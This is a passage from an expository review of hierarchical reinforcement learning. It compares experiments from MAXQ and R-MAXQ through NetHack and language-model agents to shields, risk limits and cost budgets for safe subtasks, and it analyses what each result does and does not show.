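Parr and Russell then compared Q-learning with and without the machines, averaging over ten runs. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that the hierarchical agent reached after 270,000, a 33-fold difference. Even after 20,000,000 iterations, ordinary Q-learning had not done as well as the hierarchical agent. It should eventually have caught up, because no restricted policy can beat the optimal one, but the experiment was too short to show when.

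Parr and Russell do not define an iteration for the hierarchical agent. The saving in experience is 33-fold if an iteration is one primitive action, but smaller if it is one decision at a choice point, because the agent then took several moves per iteration. They also point out that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into the machines. The experiment can't separate the effects of fewer actions, longer actions and better exploration on learning, because the machines changed all three together.

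Dietterich's MAXQ version of the maze program learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning, with almost no help from state abstraction. Some of this gain may come from exploration and starting values rather than the hierarchy. The flat agent chose a random action with a probability that fell during training, while the MAXQ agent tried every action ten times in each state before it began choosing the best one. The agents also used different learning rates, and Dietterich chose the MAXQ agent's starting values carefully. For example, the value for what follows leaving an intersection started at about −40, because the next hallway takes about 40 steps in the worst case.

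### A passenger who changes destination

Dietterich's taxi experiment separates the parts better. Each move had a 0.8 probability of going the right way and a 0.1 probability of slipping to each side. The passenger sometimes changed destination during the drive. Dietterich compared four agents over 100 trials. He tuned each agent separately to match or beat his best hand-written policy in as few primitive actions as possible.

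| Agent | Early reward | Speed of learning | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Q-learning | lowest | about 80,000 steps to reach the best hierarchical level | optimal |
| MAXQ without state abstraction | better than flat | slower than flat | overtaken by flat |
| MAXQ with state abstraction | better than flat | about 40,000 steps to reach the best hierarchical level | best the hierarchy allows |
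| The same, reselecting at every step | better than flat | faster than without reselecting | optimal |

The second agent had both restricted and longer actions, but it stored a separate value for every state. It did better than the flat agent at first and then fell behind, so restricting and lengthening the actions improved early reward but did not shorten training overall. Dietterich's explanation, that the restrictions prevented illegal pickups and putdowns, is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate their effect because every agent with restricted actions also had longer ones.

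State abstraction accounts for the difference between the second agent and the third. Under Dietterich's exploration settings, each subtask began by choosing actions almost at random and became slightly less random each time it succeeded. With these settings, exploration in Put would fade after about 15,500 successful deliveries without abstraction, but after only about 130 with it. When Put ignored irrelevant features, it could learn from far fewer deliveries, so the agent could stop exploring much sooner. Part of the gain from abstraction therefore came from shorter exploration.

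The third agent's final reward was limited because it had to finish driving to the old destination. The fourth agent avoided this limit by reselecting its subtasks more often. At first it ran them for up to 500 primitive actions, but after about 50 trials it was reselecting at every step. Its reward dropped during the change but soon recovered. Liu and Jing also found gains from reselecting in their October 2026 tests.

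Results were similar on Kaelbling's 10 by 10 grid over 100 runs. With abstraction, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning. Without abstraction, MAXQ had less than a third as many values to learn as the flat agent, but it learned much more slowly and never matched Dietterich's hand-written policy.

### Adding a model of the environment

The agents in Dietterich's experiments explored partly at random, so a hierarchy could help them simply by keeping them away from useless actions. An agent that plans its exploration might need less help. *Hierarchical Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jong and Stone, 2008) tested this by combining MAXQ with R-MAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002.

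An R-MAX agent records what happens each time it tries an action in a state. Until it has tried the action $m$ times there, it plans as if the action brings the largest possible reward. After $m$ attempts, it plans with the recorded averages. This optimism leads the agent to travel even to distant states to try actions it has rarely tried there.

The combined algorithm, R-MAXQ, learns the primitive actions in the same way and calculates everything above them. Suppose subtask $a$ calls child $c$ in state $s$. Let $R_a(s)$ be the expected reward until the subtask ends and $P_a(s,x)$ the probability that it ends in state $x$, reduced by any discounting along the way. Then

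$$R_a(s) = R_c(s) + \sum_{s'} P_c(s,s')\,R_a(s')$$

$$P_a(s,x) = P_c(s,x) + \sum_{s'} P_c(s,s')\,P_a(s',x)$$

where the sums cover the states in which $a$ has not ended. For example, suppose a taxi is next to its target, and a move reaches the target 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the taxi where it is. Without discounting, the first equation gives $R = -1 + 0.2R$, so the expected reward is −1.25. The second gives a probability of 1 that the taxi ends at the target. The agent doesn't have to run Navigate many times to learn this, because it can work it out from its records of single moves. It also plans only over the states that the current subtask can reach from where it is.

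Jong and Stone tested R-MAXQ on the taxi problem with noisy moves and a passenger who did not change destination. They set $m$ to 5 and ran each agent 100 times. R-MAXQ earned much more total reward than R-MAX, but R-MAX needed far fewer episodes to settle on an optimal policy. They had expected R-MAXQ to do no better than R-MAX without state abstraction, because R-MAX already explores systematically.

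The difference in total reward came from illegal actions. R-MAX tried Putdown in 396 states where it fails, while R-MAXQ tried it in only 12. R-MAX also tried Pickup in 100 states where the passenger was already aboard, which R-MAXQ never did. Each agent tried an action five times before believing its record, and each failure brought a penalty of 10, so Jong and Stone calculated the extra loss as

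$$10 \times (396 - 12 + 100) \times 5 = 24{,}200$$

This figure can be split further using the guards described earlier. The guard on Put rules out 300 of the useless putdowns, those with nobody aboard, and the guard on Get rules out the 100 useless pickups. Together these account for 20,000 points. With a passenger aboard, the permitted sets would still allow a Putdown on squares without a stand. R-MAXQ doesn't try it there because Navigate always runs until the taxi reaches a stand, so Put only selects actions at a stand. This commitment to finishing subtasks avoids another 84 useless putdowns, or 4,200 points. By this calculation, the guards produced about five sixths of the saving and the commitment produced the rest.

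The same commitment slowed the end of training. Get could try Pickup on a square away from a stand only if an episode started on that square. R-MAX sought out such squares early, whereas R-MAXQ came across them by chance over hundreds of episodes. The hierarchy only delayed these mistakes, which a guard on Pickup would have prevented.

In a preliminary test, Jong and Stone kept the four Navigate subtasks but also let Root call all six primitive actions. The agent's learning curves were then indistinguishable from those of R-MAX. So longer actions alone did not help this agent, and the gain depended on restricting what it could do. This may not hold for an agent that explores at random, because a long action can take it to places it would otherwise rarely reach.

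They also gave both agents state abstraction, which made R-MAXQ learn much faster but helped R-MAX much less. One reason is that a flat agent has to know whether the passenger is aboard to predict what Putdown will do. In the hierarchy, the agent can call Put only with a passenger aboard, so Putdown can ignore that feature. This restriction makes the abstraction possible, so no experiment could attribute their joint benefit to one or the other.

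### Forty billion steps of NetHack

In these small problems, hierarchies mostly helped early in training. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, found the reverse in NetHack, a computer game in which a player explores a large dungeon and can take tens of thousands of turns to win. Their main reward was for revealing new parts of the map, and they wrote four others, for going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience.

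The agent has two levels. A controller chooses a weight for each of the five rewards and a duration between 1 and 128 steps. A low-level policy then acts to maximize the weighted reward for that duration. Each weight has three possible settings, so the controller can choose from 243 combinations of weights. An earlier method, Scalable Option Learning, lets the controller choose only one reward at a time. Both methods leave all primitive actions available to the low-level policy.

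Matthews and colleagues trained each agent for 40 billion steps with five random seeds. The new method learned more slowly than the others at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps, and finished with a higher reward. It found Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon, about twice as often as the next best agent. Players enter Sokoban by going back up a staircase, although most progress in the game comes from going down.

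Matthews and colleagues tested the common assumption that a hierarchy helps in such a game because the upper level can plan further ahead. They varied the discount factor in runs of 8 billion steps. The flat agent improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995 and collapsed beyond that. Changing the controller's discount factor made little difference to the hierarchical agent. Even with a factor close to 0.99, which gives most weight to the next hundred steps or so, the hierarchical agent did better than the flat agent at 0.9995.

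In a second test, Matthews and colleagues varied the number of rewards. The new method generally improved with more rewards, while Scalable Option Learning got worse. They concluded that the benefit could come from better exploration, since the controller can try many mixtures of behaviour and change them during a game.

These tests make long-range planning by the controller an unlikely explanation, but they don't fully isolate the effect of exploration. The low-level policy kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout, so part of the agent always had an effective horizon of about a thousand steps. Matthews and colleagues also report no version in which the controller had to choose new weights at every step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the variety of behaviours and how much from keeping to one behaviour for a while.

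The limited tuning of the flat agents is another weakness. Matthews and colleagues also trained flat agents on the extra rewards, but tried the rewards only one at a time and all together, because testing every combination of three strengths for four rewards would have required 81 settings with five runs each. A better fixed combination might have narrowed the gap, although finding one automatically is part of what the hierarchical method offers.

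### Language-model agents that set themselves subgoals

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar hierarchies to agents built on language models. In *HiPER* (2026), a single model outputs a decision to keep or replace its current subgoal, a new subgoal if needed, and an action at each turn. The subgoal is a short text, such as "heat the object". The agent keeps all its primitive actions.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares HiPER with two flat methods, GRPO and GiGPO, and with the paper's own method, STAC. GRPO makes several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GiGPO adds similar comparisons for individual steps. STAC is HiPER with small penalties for replacing a subgoal after a single turn or keeping it for too long. The table gives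 the percentage of tasks that a model with 0.6 billion parameters completed, averaged over three seeds. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Agent | ALFWorld, best | ALFWorld, final | WebShop, best | WebShop, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (flat) | 37.5 | 35.9 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| GiGPO (flat) | 59.1 | 59.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| HiPER | 83.3 | 81.5 | 61.4 | 56.5 |
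| STAC | 91.4 | 89.3 | 69.3 | 67.5 |

HiPER finished 22 points ahead of the better flat method on ALFWorld and 5 points ahead on WebShop. Longer actions cannot explain all of this gain, because by the end of training HiPER was replacing a subgoal after one turn on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. Writing down a subgoal may help even if it lasts only one turn. HiPER also learns a value function to judge its subgoals and actions, whereas the two flat methods compare attempts with each other. No flat agent in the comparison had a value function, so the results can't separate the effect of subgoals from that of a different way of assigning credit.

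STAC tests longer actions more directly, because it changes only the learning signal for keeping or replacing a subgoal. Early replacements fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, and subgoals lasted an average of 4.0 and 2.9 turns. The best scores rose by about 8 points on both tasks. With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the ALFWorld gain runs from 0.2 to 16.0 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. One HiPER run ended with only 1.6% of its outputs in the required format, while every STAC run stayed above 99%, so some of STAC's gain may come from preventing such breakdowns.

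The "best" columns show each agent's highest score from evaluations every five updates, so they overstate the final performance of an agent that later gets worse. With a second model of about a billion parameters, STAC's score on ALFWorld fell from 52.1 at its best to 40.4 at the end, and HiPER's fell from 28.6 to 17.2. The final score is more useful to a designer who plans to stop training at a fixed time.

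### Subagents with restricted tools

Other language-model agents hand parts of a task to subagents that can use only certain tools, such as document search or code editing. These limited sets of tools are closer to MAXQ's sets of permitted actions.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a main agent can open a branch with instructions for a subtask. The branch works on the subtask and returns a short report. The system then removes the intermediate steps from the main agent's context, the text that agent can read at once. A branch cannot open further branches. During training, penalties discourage the main agent from doing too much work outside branches and branches from going beyond their instructions.

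Researchers tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require evidence from several documents, and on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Context, in tokens | Research: before → after | Bugs: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 32,000 | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
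| Flat | 327,000 | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summarizes when full | 32,000 at a time | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Branches, same training as flat | 32,000 at a time | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Branches, with penalties | 32,000 at a time | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

With the same training method and a short context, branches added 12 points on the research questions. Giving the flat agent a longer context added 9 points, so most of the gain from branches came from better use of limited memory. On the software bugs, the flat agent with the long context scored slightly higher than the agent with branches when both had the same training.

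The penalties, which act as soft restrictions on what each level does, added another 5 points on research and 2 on bugs. Without them, training made the agent worse at managing its work. The share of research tasks it finished within its context limit fell from 81% to 74%, and the main agent's own text nearly doubled in length. With the penalties, that share rose to 94%. Each score comes from a single attempt per task, and the 5-point gain on research amounts to only eight questions.

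Most of the branching agent's lead over the short-context flat agent existed before training, so the saving was not mainly in learning. On research questions, it led by 13 points before any training and by 12 after both agents had the same training. On bugs, its lead grew from 6 points to 8. Equal numbers of training updates also gave the agents different amounts of experience, because they took different numbers of actions. After training with penalties, the branching agent made about 19 tool calls per research question, compared with 10 for the long-context flat agent.

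*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the levels more strictly. It uses one language model in two roles with different permitted tools. In the first role, the model reads short summaries of all the work so far, chooses a saved point to continue from, and writes an instruction. It can approve a finished answer, but it cannot search documents or edit the answer. In the second role, it has the ordinary tools, sees only the line of work it is continuing, and must end by saving its progress or proposing an answer.

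Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same kind of research question and compared it with a flat agent and with Sun and colleagues' branching agent. They ran eight attempts at each of 150 test questions. The last column gives the number of searches and documents read per attempt after training.

| Agent | Context limit, in tokens | Correct before training (%) | Correct after training (%) | Searches and reads |
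|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 32,000 | 36.2 | 41.5 | 5.4 |
| Flat | 254,000 | not reported | 42.7 | 8.0 |
| Branches | 32,000 | 33.1 | 42.8 | 12.8 |
| TreeFlex | 32,000 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 30.4 |

TreeFlex was 7.4 points ahead of the flat agent before training and 7.3 points ahead afterwards, so it gave better answers but did not learn more from the same number of training questions. This time, a longer context barely helped the flat agent, which usually stopped long before filling the extra space.

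TreeFlex also made nearly six times as many searches and reads as the flat agent. To check whether this alone explained its lead, Li and colleagues ran the flat agent five times on each question and took the most common answer. This used 27 searches and reads and reached 44.0%, still 4.8 points behind TreeFlex for a similar amount of searching. The repeated flat attempts mostly found the same documents. Eight of them together read 34% of the documents that contained relevant evidence, the same share as one TreeFlex attempt. At least part of the gain therefore came from exploring more widely.

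Li and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. Seven versions of TreeFlex with different training settings scored between 44.2% and 48.8%, and the table reports the highest score. All seven beat the flat agent, but the lowest by less than 3 points.

Li and colleagues' tests on software bugs show how much a comparison can depend on the baseline's instructions. Before training, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 51.1% of the bugs with TreeFlex, compared with 31.7% for the branching agent. But the branching agent opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 attempts, so it was hardly using its hierarchy. When they rewrote its instructions to ask for a series of small branches, its score rose to 49.5%, which removed nearly all of TreeFlex's lead.

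After training, TreeFlex rose to 54.9% and the branching agent with new instructions fell to 45.2%. The reward explains at least some of that fall. In training, this agent earned a reward only if it declared the task finished, whereas the final test graded its work either way. The share of bugs it fixed without declaring the task finished fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. Li and colleagues did not test a flat agent on these bugs, so the results don't show what either hierarchy gained over having none.

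Neither study tested the same hierarchy with every tool available at every level, so the effect of restricting tools is unknown. The nearest evidence is the gain from Sun and colleagues' penalties, but the penalties also changed what the agent learned to put in its branches. A direct test would let TreeFlex's first role search documents itself and keep everything else the same.

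## Adding safety checks and cost limits to subtasks

An agent limited to certain actions or tools can still cause harm with the ones it is allowed, as in the earlier examples of the flooded square and the empty fuel tank. When harm depends on outcomes, the designer also needs a check that predicts what an action or subtask will do.

A safety check can apply to each primitive action or to each call to a subtask. A check on single actions may detect danger too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* gives the example of a car accelerating towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but may leave too little room to stop if the light turns red. A check on the whole subtask can catch this before the subtask starts. But it has to predict many steps instead of one, and it can only allow or reject the whole call. If the usual route to Red crosses a dangerous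 square, the check can reject Navigate(Red), but it cannot make the taxi take a detour.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on checking other kinds of system. The designer supplies a safety rule and a model of the environment, and a program computes the shield from them before training starts. The rule can cover sequences of events as well as single states. For example, it may require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

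The program treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in states from which it can avoid ever losing.

This makes the shield act early. Consider a car that is moving towards a cliff at three squares per step and can cut its speed by one each step. It moves two more squares and then one as it brakes, so it needs three free squares to stop. If only two are left, the car is still on the road but will go over the edge whatever it does. The shield therefore has to keep the car out of that state as well as away from the edge.

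A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, like the action masks described earlier, or replace an unsafe action with a safe one after it chooses. Either way, the rule holds from the first training step as long as the model is right.

Never breaking the rule may be too strict a demand when moves can go wrong by chance. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a toolkit from June 2026, TempestPy, that lets the designer set a limit on risk instead. The risk of an action is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

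$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from state $s'$. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above the limit.

For example, a taxi might be just west of a flooded square, with each move going in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipping to each side 10% of the time. Going east has an 80% risk of entering the flood, going north or south has a 10% risk because the taxi may slip east, and going west has no risk. With a risk limit of 5%, the shield allows only West, while a limit of 10% also allows North and South.

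The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk adds up over an episode. If an agent takes a 1% risk of breaking a rule on each of 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once. A designer who wants a limit for the whole episode therefore has to set a much lower one for each action. In some states, every action may exceed the limit. TempestPy then allows only the least risky actions, so the agent can continue even though those actions exceed the limit.

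Pranger and Könighofer tested the toolkit in two small grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent could slip into lava. With a shield set to a risk limit of 1% or 0.1%, it had few accidents and earned a high reward early in training. Without a shield, it ended with a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second, an opponent tried to catch the agent. The shield assumed that the opponent would always make the move worst for the agent, and the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without the shield, it never learned to avoid the opponent.

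TempestPy can generate the model for grid worlds of this kind. For other tasks, the designer has to write it, which can take a lot of work. The toolkit also lists every state of the model, so it can handle only small problems. A shield that replaces actions after the agent chooses them works with any learning algorithm. However, it can bias learning, because the agent may credit the action it chose with the result of the replacement.

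### The probability that an option finishes safely

To shield a whole option this way, the designer would need a model of everything that can happen while the option runs. Probabilistic Option Shielding instead learns from experience how safe the option is.

It extends an earlier method, probabilistic logic shielding, which works on single actions. The designer writes rules that give the probability that an action is safe in the current state, such as "a move is unsafe if it enters a square with a pedestrian". The rules need no information about later steps. For an option, the new method multiplies these probabilities along the way. If three steps are safe with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the option finishes safely with probability

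$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.846$$

Checking only the first action would give 0.99. Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities assumes that, once the path is known, whether one step is safe does not affect whether the others are. Because an option can take different paths, its safety is the average of these products over all the paths it might take.

The agent does not have to list the paths, because the safety of an option from one state depends on its safety from the next. Suppose the option takes action $a$ in state $s$, reaches $s'$, and stops there with probability $\beta_o(s')$. Then

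$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\bigl(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the actions the option might take and the states they might lead to. In the example, the last step has a value of 0.90, the last two have 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and all three have 0.99 × 0.855 = 0.846. If the option stopped half the time after its second step, the last two steps would have a value of 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.903, and the whole option 0.893.

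If no option can run for more than $N$ steps, only one set of probabilities satisfies this equation. Applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess gives these probabilities exactly after at most $N$ rounds. Every option must end within $N$ steps, so the initial guess no longer affects the result.

Calculating the average still requires the transition probabilities, so the agent estimates it from the transitions it observes. After each step, it moves its estimate $\hat P$ part of the way towards

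$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\bigr]$$

This works like Q-learning, except that it multiplies safety along the path instead of adding rewards. As in Q-learning, information about danger at the end of a long option takes several runs to reach the beginning. For example, if all estimates start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first run of the three-step option raises the estimate for the last step to 0.54 but barely changes the estimate for the first step, which falls to 0.4995.

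An option's safety does not depend on how often the agent chooses it, so the designer can train the safety estimates in advance, on data from any high-level policy, or let the agent learn them while it learns the task.

### Making unsafe options less likely

When the agent chooses an option, the shield multiplies the policy's probability $\Pi(o \mid s)$ for each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

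$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} \hat P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}$$

Suppose the policy gives equal probability to two options with safety estimates of 0.846 and 0.20. After reweighting, the agent chooses the more dangerous one 19% of the time. If the policy had learned to give that option a 95% probability, the agent would still choose it 82% of the time. Only an estimate of exactly zero rules an option out. If every option is dangerous, rescaling preserves only their relative safety. Two equally likely options with estimates of 0.02 and 0.01 get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, although the agent will almost certainly come to harm with either.

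The estimate also covers only what happens until the option ends. A taxi might drive safely to a corner from which every further option is dangerous, and the estimate for the first drive would not reflect this. A high estimate for every option therefore does not guarantee that the whole task is safe. The game used to compute Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, by contrast, includes everything that can happen later.

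### Tests in a simulated city

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* tests the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. Half the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The agent has four options, one each for driving to the next intersection left, right, up or down on the map. The safety rules use sensors for the four neighbouring squares, and the tests assume that the rules are correct and the sensors never fail.

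The large map has 43 by 43 squares and a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route is a long detour. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 squares. On this map, the car repeats its last move with probability 0.3 whatever the agent chooses, so braking just before a pedestrian may fail. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps with each of ten random seeds.

On the large map, the agent with safety estimates trained in advance had almost no violations. When the agent learned its estimates during training, it had 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same options but no safety method, and 83% fewer than an agent with a Lagrangian penalty, which grows automatically while the agent exceeds a cost limit. Those two were the only comparison agents that consistently learned to reach the goal. An agent that checked single actions also had few violations, but it never learned the route.

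On the stochastic map, every agent ended with a nearly optimal policy, so the comparison is cleaner.

| Compared with | Fewer violations, estimates trained in advance | Fewer violations, estimates learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| Options with a Lagrangian penalty | 99% | 80% |
| Options with a fixed penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Shield on single actions | 98% | 75% |

The last row is the best evidence for checking whole options, although the two agents' actions also differ in length. Training the estimates in advance gave much better protection, but it requires collecting data on options before anyone knows how safe they are, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real road.

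Tuning runs for the rival methods show that it is hard to get the same effect with penalties. On the large map, the agent with a fixed penalty never learned to reach the goal at any of the six penalty sizes tried. The Lagrangian-penalty agent with the fewest violations, about 206 per run, never reached the goal either. The version chosen for the comparison reached it reliably but had about 773 violations per run. The shield increased computing time. Learning its estimates during training with a neural network took 36% longer than training the unshielded options on the large map and 77% longer on the stochastic one.

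### Dividing a cost budget among subtasks

Some harms are tolerable in small amounts, such as wear on a robot or time spent in a mildly hazardous area. For these, the designer can give each step a cost, separate from the reward, and limit the total cost for the whole task. In a hierarchy, this limit has to be divided among the subtasks.

Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) explain in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* why giving each subtask its own share of the total cost limit works badly. The high-level policy would have to choose a numerical limit as well as a subgoal, which makes its set of choices infinite. It is also hard to divide the total without making the limits too strict or too generous. Finally, a subtask rewarded for getting closer to its subgoal may stop short of it to keep costs down.

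Their method, HiLiTE, therefore enforces the budget only at the top level. The lower level earns a reward only for reaching its subgoal and tries to get there as cheaply as possible. At each high-level decision, the agent estimates the cost of the journey so far, $V_{\text{back}}$, and the cost of the rest, $V_{\text{ahead}}$. Both include the cost of the current subtask, $V_{\text{sub}}$, so it subtracts that once:

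$$V_{\text{back}}(s) + V_{\text{ahead}}(s) - V_{\text{sub}}(s) \le C$$

If reaching this point costs 10 on average, the current subtask costs 8 and the rest costs 12, the check adds the cost up to the end of the subtask (10 + 8 = 18) to the cost from its start onward (8 + 12 = 20), then subtracts the 8 that was counted twice. The total is 30, which just fits a budget of 30.

Pankayaraj and Varakantham proved that the agent can learn $V_{\text{back}}$ from its ordinary forward runs, even though high-level decisions last for varying numbers of steps. This lets them extend a safety guarantee from earlier work on agents without a hierarchy. The proof assumes that every subtask ends within a finite time and that the states where subtasks can start don't change during training. The guarantee also depends on accurate cost estimates, which an agent lacks early in training.

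It covers only the average cost, so a policy with a cost of 0 half the time and 60 the other half meets a limit of 30. $V_{\text{back}}$ is also an average, so an agent that has already accumulated a cost of 25 on the current journey gets the same check as one that has accumulated 5.

In a four-room grid with a cost limit of 30, where each pit the agent stepped on added 10, HiLiTE stayed within the limit and earned as much reward as a hierarchical agent that ignored costs. Two leading methods without a hierarchy exceeded the limit. In a second grid, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to the goal, those two methods stayed within the limit but earned much less reward than HiLiTE.

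### Planning a route within the budget

*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) replaces the high-level policy with a search. A low-level agent first learns to travel between nearby places and records the range of costs for each trip, not just the average. The search then builds a tree of waypoints from the starting point, adding one only if the total cost of the path to it stays within the budget.

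Knowing the range of costs allows a stricter limit, on the average cost of the worst journeys (conditional value at risk). Suppose nine journeys in ten cost 4 and the tenth costs 40. With a limit of 10, the overall average of 7.6 is acceptable, but the average for the worst 10% of journeys is 40, well over the limit.

Lu and colleagues proved that the search approaches the best route within the budget as it tries more waypoints, and that every route it returns meets the budget according to the learned costs. The real costs can be higher if the learned ones are inaccurate. In a maze with two hazardous areas, each step in a hazard cost 0, 1 or 2 at random, and the budget was 10. The table shows averages over 100 journeys. SORB is an earlier planner that ignores costs.

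| Journeys that the budget covers | Average cost of those journeys | Share of all journeys costing over 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% | 8.5 | 16% | 47.8 |
| Worst 50% | 9.2 | 11% | 48.6 |
| Worst 10% | 12.1 | 7% | 48.6 |
| None (SORB) | – | 30.5% | 53.0 |

The agent slightly exceeded the strictest limit, which Lu and colleagues attribute to approximations in the learned costs. Tightening the limit from the loosest to the strictest added less than one step to the average path. Two constrained agents without a hierarchy almost never reached the goal in this maze when costs were fixed.

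The low-level agent never uses the budget, so a designer can change the budget without retraining anything. This also means the budget gives no protection during training, when the low-level agent learns the costs of hazards by driving through them.

### Penalizing unpredictable outcomes

Costs require somebody to label what is harmful. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Safe option-critic*, avoid this by treating a behaviour as safe if its results are predictable. They add a penalty to option-critic, the method in which the agent learns its own options. The penalty uses the prediction error $\delta$, the gap between the value that the agent expected and the reward it received plus the value of where it ended up. The agent maximizes

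$$Q(s_0,o_0) - \psi\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

where $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the state and option at the start of the episode, and $\psi$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty changes how each option acts, but not the rule for stopping it.

In their version of the four rooms, the goal is worth 50 points, and one hallway contains frozen squares that give random rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15. A move onto a frozen square therefore has an average squared error of at least 225. With $\psi$ at 0.1, an episode that starts with such a move loses at least 22.5 points, nearly half the value of the goal. Over 50 trials, agents without the penalty used both hallways about equally. Agents with the penalty learned to use the hallway without frozen squares more often, and their scores varied less.

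The method also helped in three Atari games, but the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. In Q*bert, a penalty of 0.05 raised the average score from 16,881 to 17,642 and nearly halved its standard deviation. Penalties of 0.15 and 0.25 cut the average score to 1,478 and 298, respectively. Jain and colleagues observed that agents with very large penalties explored too little.

Unpredictability is a poor measure of many harms. A pit that always subtracts 10 points is predictable once the agent has learned about it, so it adds nothing to this penalty, whereas an unexpected bonus increases it. The agent also has to visit the frozen squares to find out that their rewards vary. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where the designer wants steady results, such as managing money, than to tasks where some outcome must never happen.

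### Simulating the way to a safe subgoal

Two designs from June 2026 either check safety at both levels of a hierarchy or leave it entirely to the lower level. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) builds on Zhang and colleagues' method of choosing subgoals that the agent can reach within $k$ steps. Its method, ITES, learns a cost model, which predicts whether a place is safe, and a world model, which predicts the next state after an action. ITES penalizes the high-level policy for choosing subgoals that are probably unsafe or that lead to high costs later in the episode.

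The route to a safe subgoal can still be dangerous. While training the low-level policy, ITES therefore uses the world model to simulate a random number of steps towards the subgoal and penalizes the policy if the simulation ends somewhere unsafe. Because the number of steps varies, these checks cover the whole route on average. Gorbov and colleagues found that adding up the predicted costs of every step instead made training less stable, partly because the world model's errors build up over long simulations.

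The ITES experiments used a four-legged robot in two mazes and a robot arm pushing an object, with five random seeds. The last two columns show results for the flat agent with the highest success rate.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | ITES: cost | Flat agent: success | Flat agent: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
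| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

Several other flat agents had low costs in the C-shaped maze because they stood still, so they never reached the goal. A hierarchical agent with a Lagrangian penalty is a fairer comparison. It succeeded about as often as ITES in that maze, but ITES had 42% lower costs. Most of the gain in success therefore comes from the hierarchy, and much of the gain in safety comes from the two models.

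The average costs were all within the limits, but not every individual result was. In the C-shaped maze, the average cost of 15.2 has a standard deviation of 17.3, which is too large for every result to have been below the limit of 25. ITES also begins with 30,000 random steps to train its models, without any protection. The designer has to specify by hand which features of the state make up a subgoal, which is difficult when the robot sees only camera images.

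### Projecting movements onto a safe set

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) control groups of robots that must not collide. Each robot's high-level policy learns to choose nearby positions as subgoals. The low-level controller, which does not learn, calculates a direct movement towards the subgoal and then adjusts it as needed to keep the robot a safe distance from everything around it.

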